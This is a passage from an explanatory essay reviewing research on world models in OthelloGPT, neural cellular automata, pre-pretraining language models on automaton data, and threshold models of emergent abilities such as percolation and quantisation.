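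In the editing experiments, the network's predictions followed the edits, which is stronger evidence that it uses its board than Krakauer and colleagues allowed. The experiments don't show how the network computes the board. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined individual neurons and concluded that the network has no general procedure for tracing lines of discs. The network seemed to rely on many narrow rules, each covering a few squares, such as when a move on one particular square changes the colour of the discs next to it.

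These two readings are compatible, because a network can use narrow rules to build a fairly accurate representation of the board. An automaton's rule table is also a list of narrow cases, but it covers every possible case, whereas a collection of heuristics may have gaps that show up only in unusual games.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test for whether a network that predicts well has learned the true state of its world. They train the network further on a small new task whose answers depend only on that state, then see how it generalises to new inputs. In a board game, a network that relies on the true state should treat two sequences of moves alike if and only if they lead to the same board. One of their networks predicted planetary orbits very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its predictions fitted strange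 formulas that varied from sample to sample instead of Newton's law of gravitation.

In Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards as the same if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, the boards it got wrong often had exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. This coarse-graining works for one move but can fail afterwards, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later. However, the test only measures what a network learns most readily from a few new examples. A network might represent the full board internally but extend some other pattern more easily.

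Researchers could carry out these experiments because they knew the rules of Othello and the laws of motion. For most of what a language model writes about, they would first have to decide what the true state is. A model's correct answers about a legal case, for example, might depend on a representation of the parties and their obligations or on many verbal patterns. Probes and edits can still test a specific proposal, but they can't rule out a better one that nobody has considered.

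### Automata with a trained rule

In a neural cellular automaton, the trained network is itself the automaton's rule, rather than a predictor of one. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted a rule that would grow a given picture from a single cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one gives its opacity, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning, so the network can learn to use them for signals between cells.

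At each step, a cell reads its own 16 numbers and estimates how each one changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the 3 × 3 neighbourhood. A small network with about 8,000 parameters, the same for every cell, turns the resulting 48 numbers into 16 changes, which the cell adds to its state. Each cell skips the update with probability one half, so that the cells do not depend on a shared clock. This avoids the problem Huberman and Glance found in the prisoner's dilemma. Finally, the model sets a cell to zero unless it or one of its neighbours has an opacity above 0.1, so the picture can grow only from cells that are already there.

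To train the rule, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from one cell, ran the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, and compared the visible colours with the target picture. They then worked backwards through the steps to find how each parameter should change. The trained automata grew the picture well. When run for longer, some kept the picture, but others faded away or grew without limit, because training had only rewarded matching the picture at the end of the 64 to 96 steps.

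The researchers fixed this by training the rule on its own results. They kept a pool of 1,024 grids. In each training round, they drew a few grids from the pool, replaced the worst with a fresh single cell, ran the automaton, and put the results back. The rule now often started from a finished picture and had to maintain it, and the picture became an attractor. In another experiment, they erased a random circle from some of the best grids in each round, and the automaton learned to regrow the missing part. Some automata could repair themselves a little without this training, but much less reliably.

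The cells' ability to repair themselves and the picture they form both came mostly from training, rather than from local interaction alone. Although no central controller directs the cells while they grow, one directed their training by comparing the entire grid with the target at the end of each run. The failures are just as instructive for AI developers, since a system that behaves well for the length of its training runs may behave quite differently when run for longer.

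Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained a neural cellular automaton with 18,658 parameters to judge whether an arithmetic expression is well formed. For example, "id + id × id" is well formed, but "id + × id" is not. An expression of *L* symbols gets an *L* × *L* grid, in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* reads the *i*th and *j*th symbols and its immediate neighbours in the grid. Only the corner cell, which represents the whole expression, received a training signal, which indicated whether the expression was well formed. After training on expressions of up to 12 symbols, the automaton made no mistakes on test expressions of up to 1,000 symbols.

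Wei compared the final grid with the chart that CKY, a standard parsing algorithm, fills in for every stretch of symbols. The correlation was about 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.22 to 0.25 for three other grammars. Freezing the half of the grid that corresponds to the chart reduced accuracy from 100 to about 85 per cent, while freezing the other half had no effect. The chart-like region therefore contributes to the answer, but the automaton can judge most expressions without updating it.

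Wei takes the results as evidence of hierarchical processing that no finite-state machine, a device with a fixed amount of memory, could match. The long test expressions do not support this, because the legal ones contained no brackets. A finite-state machine can recognise such expressions at any length by checking that names and operators alternate. The main automaton failed on expressions with brackets nested two or more deep. Another version, trained with many examples nested up to four deep, handled ten levels of pure nesting. This is better evidence for Wei's claim, although the same training made that version worse at long expressions.

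Two of Wei's other tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The automaton recovers after the entire grid is reset to zero, but zero is its normal starting state, so the reset only restarts it. As a control, Wei trained the automaton on two languages without hierarchy and found almost no structure in the grid. Both languages can be checked by looking at neighbouring symbols. A language that requires an even number of *a*s also has no hierarchy, but checking it would require information to cross the grid, which might produce structure too. Wei does not present the automaton as a model of large language models. The architecture helps the automaton a good deal by giving every pair of symbols its own cell, in the same layout as the chart.

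### Wolfram's rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram looked for systems simple enough to show every step of learning in a picture. One is the rule array, an automaton in which every position, at every step, has its own choice between two rules. Training adjusts these choices, as it adjusts the weights of a neural network. A program changes one choice at random, runs the automaton, and keeps the change if the result is no further from the goal than before. The goal might be a pattern that dies out after a specified number of steps, or the correct output for each of a set of inputs.

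This crude procedure often succeeded. Different training runs produced different arrays, and Wolfram could usually see no plan in them. He concluded that machine learning picks out pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together and do the job, rather than building orderly mechanisms. He thought there were a great many such pieces. If he is right, we should not expect a general account of how a trained network reaches its answers.

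The arrays support the first part of this argument, that random changes can find a working solution when enough solutions exist. They are weaker evidence for the second part. A goal such as dying out after exactly 50 steps has no internal structure, so there is no orderly mechanism for training to discover. Where the task did have structure, researchers have found some of it inside the network, such as the board in the Othello model and the matching of situations to outcomes in Guo and Liu's transformers. A patternless-looking picture is also poor evidence of irreducibility, as Rule 90 shows. Finally, developers train language models by calculating each adjustment from the loss, which may lead to different kinds of solution than random changes do.

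Language models provide some support for Wolfram's view. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who found massive complexity behind a model's responses, even in simple contexts, and thought that only an overwhelmingly large diagram of causes could describe it faithfully. A mechanism that needs a huge diagram can still have a useful coarse description, just as the 14-state universal automaton has a four-state summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld used the automaton's complete rule table to search for that summary. Researchers who study a language model have all its parameters, but they don't know which of its inputs and internal states they can safely treat as equivalent.

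## Language models pretrained on automaton data

Researchers have also trained language models on the output of automata to see whether this helps with other tasks, such as chess or English. If it does, part of what a language model gains from text doesn't depend on the text's meaning, and simple rules could supply that part with fewer resources. The experiments use real transformers, which differ from large language models mainly in scale. One group reported benefits in 2025 and another in 2026. Later work found that the 2026 group's improvement in predicting text depended on how the group initialized the models' weights, although automaton data may still help when text is scarce.

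### One model for each elementary rule

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on each elementary rule they selected. They ran every rule for 1,000 steps from random starting rows and cut out random windows, each 60 rows long and 100 cells wide. Each model took in a whole row at a time instead of a token, and learned to predict either the next row or the row five steps ahead.

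They then froze the middle layers and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks. As in reservoir computing, the frozen layers could contribute only what they already contained. Since even random layers contribute something, the comparison included an untrained transformer.

The four tasks were easy grid puzzles, hard grid puzzles, chess and Nim. In the easy puzzles, coloured squares changed colour in a fixed order and the model had to predict the next grid. In the hard ones, shapes also turned and moved. In chess, the model had to predict the next move in games between players rated 2200 or higher. In Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps, it had to find the best move.

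Most models eventually solved the grid puzzles almost perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues compared how fast they learned. They defined efficiency as 1 divided by the number of epochs, or rounds of training, that a model needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy. A model that took 200 epochs therefore scored 0.005. Nim was so hard that they lowered the threshold to 20 per cent. For chess, they used final accuracy instead.

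Their main measure of complexity was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct substrings in a rule's output. They also tried the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a small change to the starting row spreads and is therefore a more direct measure of chaos. The correlations with performance were:

| Task | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | 0.73 | 0.54 |
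| Hard puzzles | 0.39 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Chess | 0.44 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Nim | 0.63 | Not reported |

Models trained on less compressible output did better on all four tasks, but the size of the effect varies considerably. A correlation of 0.39 means complexity accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between models. In chess, all the accuracies were between roughly 18 and 21 per cent, and the published statistics imply that the correlation was calculated from only about 34 models.

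The amount of training may explain part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues stopped training each model when its predictions on held-out data stopped improving, and in a separate test they found that more complex rules took more data to learn. The models trained on complex rules therefore probably trained for longer, and the experiment does not separate the effect of longer training from the effect of complexity.

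### The "sweet spot" and the conjecture about intelligence

Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity, where data is hard to predict but still predictable, and linked it to the edge of chaos. The correlations do not show a sweet spot, because performance would have to rise and then fall as complexity increases. The evidence for a fall is that models pretrained on some chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the hard puzzles and chess, while those pretrained on class 4 rules did best at chess. Zhang and colleagues suggested that chaotic output is too random to learn from.

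This explanation doesn't fit the three rules well. Each row completely determines the next, and Rule 150 has the same kind of shortcut as Rule 90. Two steps change every second cell exactly as one step would if those cells formed their own row. Rule 150 is awkward to learn because it tests whether three cells contain an odd number of 1s, so a network that uses only two of them can do no better than guess. Rule 105 always gives the opposite output to Rule 150, and Rule 146 differs from Rule 150 in only one of its eight outputs. The poor results for all three rules may therefore have more to do with odd and even counts than with chaos.

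Complexity also correlated (0.66) with the models' attention to the last ten rows, although the rule uses only the current one. The model for Rule 179, whose output repeats every two steps, attended to every other row. Zhang and colleagues inferred that models trained on complex data learn more elaborate solutions and can reuse parts of them on other tasks. This is possible, but attention scores only show where a model takes information from. Researchers would have to alter the earlier rows inside the model to find out whether its predictions depend on them, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

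When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the time order of the rows, the resulting models learned the easy puzzles much more slowly, and two of the eight never reached 80 per cent. The models trained on unshuffled rows must therefore have gained something from how the patterns develop, not only from how single rows look. However, the eight rules include at most five distinct ones, because 41 and 97, 54 and 147, and 110 and 137 are pairs that differ only by swapping left with right or 0 with 1.

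The experiments support the claim that, within one small family of rules, models trained on less compressible output tend to adapt faster to a few narrow tasks. They don't test the paper's much larger conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". Every model still had to train its input and output layers on examples of the task, the best ones predicted about a fifth of the chess moves, and none was compared with a model trained on text.

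### Automaton data before ordinary text

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Dan Lee, Seungwook Han and colleagues asked whether brief training on automaton data makes a language model better at predicting text. Researchers call this extra stage pre-pretraining because it comes before pretraining.

The data came from neural cellular automata with random weights. Each automaton was a 12 × 12 grid with joined edges, whose cells had one of ten colours. A small network with random, fixed weights took the 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a cell and gave its next colour, with a very small amount of randomness. Lee and colleagues then prepared the training data as follows:

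1. They drew a new network and a new starting grid for every sequence and ran the automaton.
2. They compressed the result with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and kept it only if the compressed version was more than half the size of the original.
3. They cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2 × 2 cells and turned each block into a token. Four cells with ten colours allow 10,000 different blocks.
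4. They joined successive grids into one long line, with markers between them, and trained a transformer to predict the next token.

A sequence of 1,024 tokens holds about 27 grids. The whole data set had 164 million tokens, or about 160,000 sequences, each with a different rule. An ordinary processor can generate it in minutes. Because the rule changes with every sequence, the model can predict later grids well only by working out the rule from the earlier ones.

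After this stage, Lee and colleagues replaced the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back, kept everything else, and trained the model on text as usual. The models had between 400 million and 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained some models on text alone and others whose first stage used the same amount of different data, either a formal language of nested brackets or web text from the C4 or FineWeb-Edu collection.

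They measured the results by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, the same as for a blind choice among four tokens. Lower is better. With 1.6 billion parameters, the final perplexities were:

| First stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
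| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| C4 text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| FineWeb-Edu text | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

The abstract reports perplexity up to 6 per cent lower and convergence up to 1.6 times faster. The second figure means that a model trained on text alone needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity as the model pretrained on automaton data, even counting the latter's automaton tokens. The same improvement looks larger as a percentage of perplexity than as a percentage of loss. On web text, perplexity fell by 5.7 per cent, while loss fell by 2.2 per cent, from about 2.69 to 2.63.

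The improvement on reasoning tests was smaller and less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren, the models solved 37.9 per cent of problems after automaton training and 36.6 per cent without it when allowed 32 attempts at each (pass@32). With one attempt, they solved 4.4 and 3.8 per cent. Models trained first on brackets did almost as well as those trained first on automata, and the difference was not statistically significant. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, automaton training raised the score from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent with four attempts but slightly lowered it with one, so some of that gain may come from more varied answers.

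Surprisingly, training first on automaton data prepared a model for text better than training first on text did, even when Lee and colleagues gave the comparison model about ten times as much data in that first stage (1.6 billion tokens of text). They suggested that a model initially learns mostly shallow local patterns when trained on text, whereas automaton data requires it to infer a hidden rule from the start.

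### Which automata work best

Lee and colleagues sorted their automata into bands by how far gzip could compress the output, and trained models on each band. For web text, the best band was the least compressible one, which compressed to more than 50 per cent of its original size. For code, the best was a middle band of 30 to 40 per cent. Web text and mathematics compress to about 60 to 70 per cent of their original size, and code to about 32 per cent, so the best automata were roughly as compressible as the text the models trained on next.

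This is evidence against a single level of complexity that is ideal for all purposes. If the complexity of the training data has to match that of the target data, we can infer little about English from the level that works best for grid puzzles. Results for web text also showed no sign of a decline at the highest complexities tested. However, the evidence for matching comes from very few kinds of text, and the effect of the number of colours complicates it. Automata with two colours produce simpler data, yet models continued to improve with more of it after the gains from ten or fifteen colours had levelled off.

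Compressibility is an imperfect measure of complexity because random noise gets the highest complexity score. The score also depends on the compression program. Gzip can hardly shorten the rows that Rule 150 produces from a random starting row, although that row and a table of eight entries are enough to reproduce them. Lempel-Ziv complexity has the same weakness. A high score can mean rich structure, plain noise, or structure the program cannot find.

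Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that separates structure from noise. A data set can be described by writing down a model of it and then listing whatever the model fails to predict. Of all the models that run within a given time limit, one makes the whole description shortest, and epiplexity is the length of the part that describes that model. The length of the rest measures the randomness that an observer with that much computing power cannot remove.

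A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network on the data, plot its loss, and measure the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is tiny for a constant sequence, because the loss drops to zero almost at once, and zero for random digits, because the loss never drops. If the loss falls steadily from 3 to 1 nats per token over a million tokens, the area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million nats (about 1.4 million bits).

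In standard information theory, running a fixed rule can't add information, so a long run of the Game of Life contains no more information than its rule and starting grid. An observer with limited time can't simulate every step, however, and benefits from learning about gliders and their collisions instead. Finzi and colleagues argue that a network in this position can end up with more structure than the rule that generated its data. This suggests automata could be useful training material, but they warn that epiplexity, their measure of the structure such an observer can learn, does not guarantee that the structure will help with any other task. The simple estimate of epiplexity, the area between the training loss curve and its final value, can also be too high if the network learns slowly for an unrelated reason, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

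This kind of pretraining may not require automata. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters through neural networks with random weights and trained a transformer on their outputs. Without any training on real data, the transformer predicted six simple test sets better than chance, and on some of them it beat a standard method that predicts each character from the few before it. Larger models did better, and a model pretrained this way learned from real data faster than one trained from scratch. Bloem attributes this to patterns that most computed data share. For example, a character that is common early in a sequence will probably be common later too. Patterns peculiar to one random network average out over many networks. On some of his artificial test sets, though, the transformer did no better than the standard method.

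### Attempts to repeat the gains

Lee and colleagues tested whether automaton training merely leaves a model with better starting weights. In one control, they gave a new 400-million-parameter model random weights with the same simple statistics as the weights of a model trained on automata. In another, they set the starting weights with a published formula that imitates the attention patterns of trained transformers. The perplexities were 17.77 and 17.81, hardly better than the 17.83 from ordinary starting weights, compared with 16.32 after automaton training. They concluded that starting weights alone could not explain the benefit.

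Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, instead looked for improvements to the ordinary model, which these controls had left unchanged. They ran the published code for the 400-million-parameter experiment and found a gain of 5.4 per cent, compared with the 8.6 per cent that Lee and colleagues had reported. They attributed the difference to settings that the original paper did not specify.

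Stern and colleagues then changed the scale of the random initial values in the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. The original code used a standard deviation of 1 for these values and 0.02 for the weights of the middle layers. When they used 0.02 for both, the model without automaton training improved by 9.0 per cent, more than the gain from automaton training. The model with automaton training improved less, and the two models then performed equally well. It isn't clear why automaton training makes up for large initial embeddings. The control with copied statistics is evidence against the simplest explanation, that automaton training only rescales the weights.

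This looks much like the artefacts in older simulations. The gain was real under the original settings, and Lee and colleagues had repeated it with several random seeds, but every run shared the same choice of scale. Stern and colleagues did not look for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so their reproduction alone doesn't show that automata are useless there. Their other experiments, in which they tuned each method separately, make a stronger case:

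- When automaton training came on top of a fixed amount of text, it helped models of 336 million parameters that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even against the best starting weights. By 1 billion tokens, the advantage had disappeared.
- When the total amount of computation was fixed, giving part of it to automata never lowered the loss on text. With only 100 million tokens of text available, it was better to go through them again.
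- A model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens gained nothing from automata or brackets.

Stern and colleagues may also have explained why text did so badly as a first stage in the earlier experiments. Between the two stages, researchers usually restart the optimiser, the part of the training program that sets the size of each adjustment. When the first stage was text, this restart raised the final loss. Without the restart, the text control did as well as a model trained on text in a single stage.

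Pretraining on brackets has a similar history. According to Stern and colleagues, Michael Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model with 1 billion parameters on brackets before 1.6 billion tokens of text lowered its loss by about 0.6 per cent. The best version of this bracket language has 128 types of bracket and allows pairs to overlap, as in "( [ ) ]". In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested whether a reported saving of up to 33 per cent of training tokens held for languages from four families. The result depended heavily on the set-up and the random seed, although small models with one particular tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) gained in most of the languages.

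Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reported more positive results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 3 billion parameters first on automaton data and then on 21 billion tokens of text. The automaton stage raised the score on ten general tests by 1.2 points, from 49.4, averaged over four mixtures of text. Starting with brackets instead raised it by 1.3 points, and starting with ordinary text by 0.2. The benefit of brackets lasted in runs of up to 100 billion tokens and in a model with 7 billion parameters, though there it was smaller.

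The two groups measured different things. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not claim that the first stage improves text prediction, and Stern and colleagues found few reliable gains on general tests. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used only one scheme to set the starting weights and ran each automaton experiment only once. Their 1.2-point gain is promising but will remain uncertain until someone repeats the tests with several schemes.

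### What the models carry over

Lee and colleagues think that training on automata teaches a model to infer a hidden rule from examples and apply it, a skill that also helps with text. This is probably not the whole explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets helped as much as training on automata, even though brackets contain no hidden rule that changes from one sequence to the next. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their models on a single rule, so training did not require those models to infer new ones.

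The evidence for habits of attention is better. Between automaton training and text training, Lee and colleagues reset different groups of weights to random values. Resetting the attention weights removed the most benefit. Keeping the other main group of weights, which processes each position separately, worsened results on web text and made almost no difference on code. Even after training on text, models that had started with automata attended to nearby tokens in the early layers and distant ones in the later layers, while ordinary models did the reverse.

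Lee and colleagues also counted induction heads, the attention heads in a transformer that find and copy earlier tokens. They showed the models a random sequence twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the earlier token it would need to copy. A head counted if it scored higher than 99 per cent of the heads in untrained models. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many induction heads as untrained ones. Since about 1 per cent of untrained heads pass by definition, this means roughly 22 per cent of the heads in the trained models passed. Models trained on text also develop induction heads, so the comparison does not show an advantage over them.

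Yamaguchi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the models' behaviour. A first stage of training on automata or brackets made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, but did not reliably improve their judgement of grammar. The helpful first stages all required a model to find a particular earlier position, such as the same cell in the previous grid. Deleting repeated items from a list required a model only to know whether an item had appeared before, and training on this task lowered the average score by 7.2 points. A lack of practice at looking things up would explain why the task didn't help, but not why it did so much harm.

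Stern and colleagues found that their models' ability to predict automata began to decline as soon as training on text started. Mixing a little automaton data into every batch preserved this ability but did not reliably improve the prediction of text. Pretraining on automata could still have a lasting benefit, since a model could forget how to predict them but keep useful attention patterns. However, these results make it harder to attribute the large gains in perplexity to a general skill, especially as those gains vanished with better starting weights. On present evidence, automata probably give a model some early practice at looking things up, which it would otherwise get from text.

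All these models are small by current standards. The largest automaton experiment, by Lee and colleagues, used 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of text. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that developers often pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens, at least a hundred times as many. The available trends are mixed. Lee and colleagues found that the saving in tokens grew as training went on, but this was with the original starting weights. Stern and colleagues compared three compute budgets and saw no sign that automata, brackets or any other first stage would overtake plain text at a larger scale. If they are right, automaton data is most useful where text is very scarce but computing power is not, as with a language that has only 50 or 100 million tokens of written material.

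## Threshold models of sudden gains in ability

Stern and colleagues judged from three sizes of training run that automaton data would not be worthwhile in larger ones. Such extrapolation works fairly well for a language model's average loss but has often failed for particular abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) calls this combination paradoxical. Some researchers have therefore borrowed models from statistical physics to describe how an ability appears once some quantity passes a threshold. So far these models fit small networks trained on artificial data better than they fit real language models, and some of the sudden gains they were meant to explain came from how researchers scored answers.

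### The jump in arithmetic

The standard example is three-digit addition, where OpenAI's GPT-3 models got 1 per cent of answers right at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases and compared them to phase transitions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

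A model's failure at a task was also poor evidence that a larger model would fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same kind of design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance. Wei and colleagues offered no general explanation for such jumps. They also warned that better training data may lower the size at which an ability appears.

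### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten-digit answers, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
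|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole answers | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.107 | 0.349 | 0.599 |

Accuracy on whole answers rises about 600-fold, even though accuracy per digit less than doubles. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest of these models would have a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero, so the test would probably not show its steady progress.

GPT-3's results on addition fit this explanation quite well. If we treat every answer as three digits long and the errors as independent, the three scores correspond to accuracies per digit of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The last step looks so large partly because the biggest model had more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest. For each doubling in size, accuracy per digit rose by about 0.19 in the first step and 0.13 in the second, so progress did not speed up.

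Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored answers by how many digits had to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, although they acknowledged that the errors are not really independent.

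Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the abilities that another researcher had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scores: whether the answer matched exactly, or whether the correct option got the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the second score disappeared when the team used the probabilities themselves.

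Smooth scores are not always better. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, but 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A score that counts correct digits rates them equally, so it may show progress when a model is no closer to being able to add. Users also mostly care about whole answers, since a program with one wrong line in ten may be useless.

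Some thresholds can't be caused by scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, and calls this a very strong counterargument to the "mirage" claim. The result refutes the claim that every threshold is an illusion, but it doesn't show whether any of the jumps in Wei and colleagues' collection had this cause.

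### Percolation

Percolation theory studies when random links join a large part of a network into a single cluster. Lubana and colleagues used it to model one kind of ability, knowing which properties can go with which objects:

1. Draw one set of *n* nodes for objects, such as "man", "lawyer" and "telephone", and another set of *m* nodes for properties, such as "walks", "stoic" and "rings".
2. Whenever a training sentence combines an object with a property, draw a link between them.
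3. Treat two nodes as related if a path of links connects them. If the text mentions a man who walks, a stoic man and a lawyer who walks, a path leads from "lawyer" to "stoic", although no sentence has combined them. No path leads from "lawyer" to "rings".
4. Assume that the model can generalise to new combinations once a large cluster has formed.

Let *p* be the probability that any given object and property have a link. An object then has about *mp* properties, and each of those leads to about *np* objects, so one object leads to

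*mp* × *np* = *nmp*²

others. As with disturbances in a random Boolean network, growth depends on whether this number is above 1. The threshold is therefore

*p* = 1/√(*nm*).

With 1,000 objects and 4,000 properties, √(*nm*) is 2,000 and the threshold is 0.0005. This corresponds to about 2,000 links out of 4 million possible ones. At that point an object has two properties on average and a property has half an object, which multiply to 1. The standard equations for very large random networks give the following cluster sizes:

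| Link probability | Links | Objects in largest cluster | Properties in largest cluster | Pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 1,000 | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.00055 | 2,200 | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.00075 | 3,000 | 71% | 41% | 29% |
| 0.00100 | 4,000 | 91% | 60% | 54% |

At twice the threshold, the training text has included only one pair in a thousand, yet paths connect more than half of all pairs. The transition is continuous because the cluster grows from almost nothing at the threshold. The model therefore predicts that a flat learning curve will bend upwards rather than jump to a new level.

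Lubana and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer trained on an invented language. The language had a simple grammar, 900 objects and 18,000 properties, and both the objects and the properties were divided equally among ten classes. Each object could appear with a random 15 per cent of the properties in its class. The model spent most of its training writing sentences freely, and the rest unscrambling sentences and writing sentences that contained given words.

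The network learned in three stages. After about 100 training steps, its sentences were grammatical. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects, and soon afterwards it improved at the two other tasks. Until roughly 10,000 steps, its descriptions, such as "the fire was large", were valid only slightly more often than the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. The share of valid descriptions then rose, eventually reaching 30 to 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues estimated that the network could have got at most 20 per cent right by remembering pairs it had seen, so it must have inferred some of the others.

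They then varied the number of properties, *m*, while keeping the number of objects fixed. The percolation model predicts that the third stage should begin after a number of steps proportional to √*m*. With four times as many properties, it should take twice as long to begin, whereas memorising a fixed share of the pairs would take four times as long. The results for descriptions closely matched the square-root prediction. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, however, the number of steps before the network began to succeed grew as *m*^1.5, so four times as many properties meant it took eight times as long. With 1,800 objects instead of 900, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this, though they suspected an interaction with other things the network was learning.

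The square root describes how the transition moves as the language grows, but not its absolute position. In a class of 90 objects and 1,800 properties, the threshold is only about 0.25 per cent of all object-property pairs, or one-sixtieth of the pairs the language allows. The network had probably been trained on far more pairs than that before its descriptions improved. If so, it needs many examples of each link or a much denser set of links than the theory requires.

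The experiment also varied the amount of data, whereas GPT-3's arithmetic improved between models of different sizes. The percolation model does not predict how many parameters a network needs to follow the paths. To apply it to a dangerous skill in a large model, researchers would first have to decide what the objects and properties are, then count the links between them in trillions of tokens of text.

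### Many small jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how sudden abilities can coexist with a smooth average loss. They suppose that prediction depends on a great many separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful much more often than others. If we rank them by how often they are useful, the frequency of number *k* is proportional to

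*k*^(−(*α* + 1)),

where *α* is a positive constant. A network learns the most useful ones first. Once it has the first *n*, the loss that it could still remove is proportional to

*n*^(−*α*).

If *α* is 1, the quanta a network has not yet learned affect about 5.8 per cent of predictions after it has learned 10 quanta, 0.60 per cent after 100, and 0.061 per cent after 1,000. Learning the hundredth quantum lowers that share by about 0.006 percentage points, so the average loss would follow a smooth curve even though a test of that one skill would show a jump.

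If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls with network size as a power law with exponent *α*. If a network also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each one, loss falls with the amount of data as a power law with exponent *α*/(*α* + 1). Researchers can therefore test the model by measuring one exponent and using it to predict the other.

Michaud and colleagues first checked that the mechanism can work. They trained small networks on 500 tasks at once. Each task was to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s, and some tasks were much more common than others. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This is a fair demonstration, but they designed the data to consist of separate skills.

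Michaud and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real text using about 10 million tokens and Pythia, a set of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Average loss fell as a power law for the six smaller models, with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest did not fit. Loss dropped sharply at a single model size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. Losses also didn't split into two groups, learned and unlearned, as they should if each prediction depends on one quantum. The researchers suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta. That may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a sharp drop can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual one to many.

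According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantisation model accurately predicts the scaling exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper's alternative "Domino" model predicts that the two exponents are equal, which fits published measurements better. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks, or quanta, from a percolation model of the training data, so percolation and quantisation may be compatible. But in that version, networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one after another.

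### Differences between random seeds

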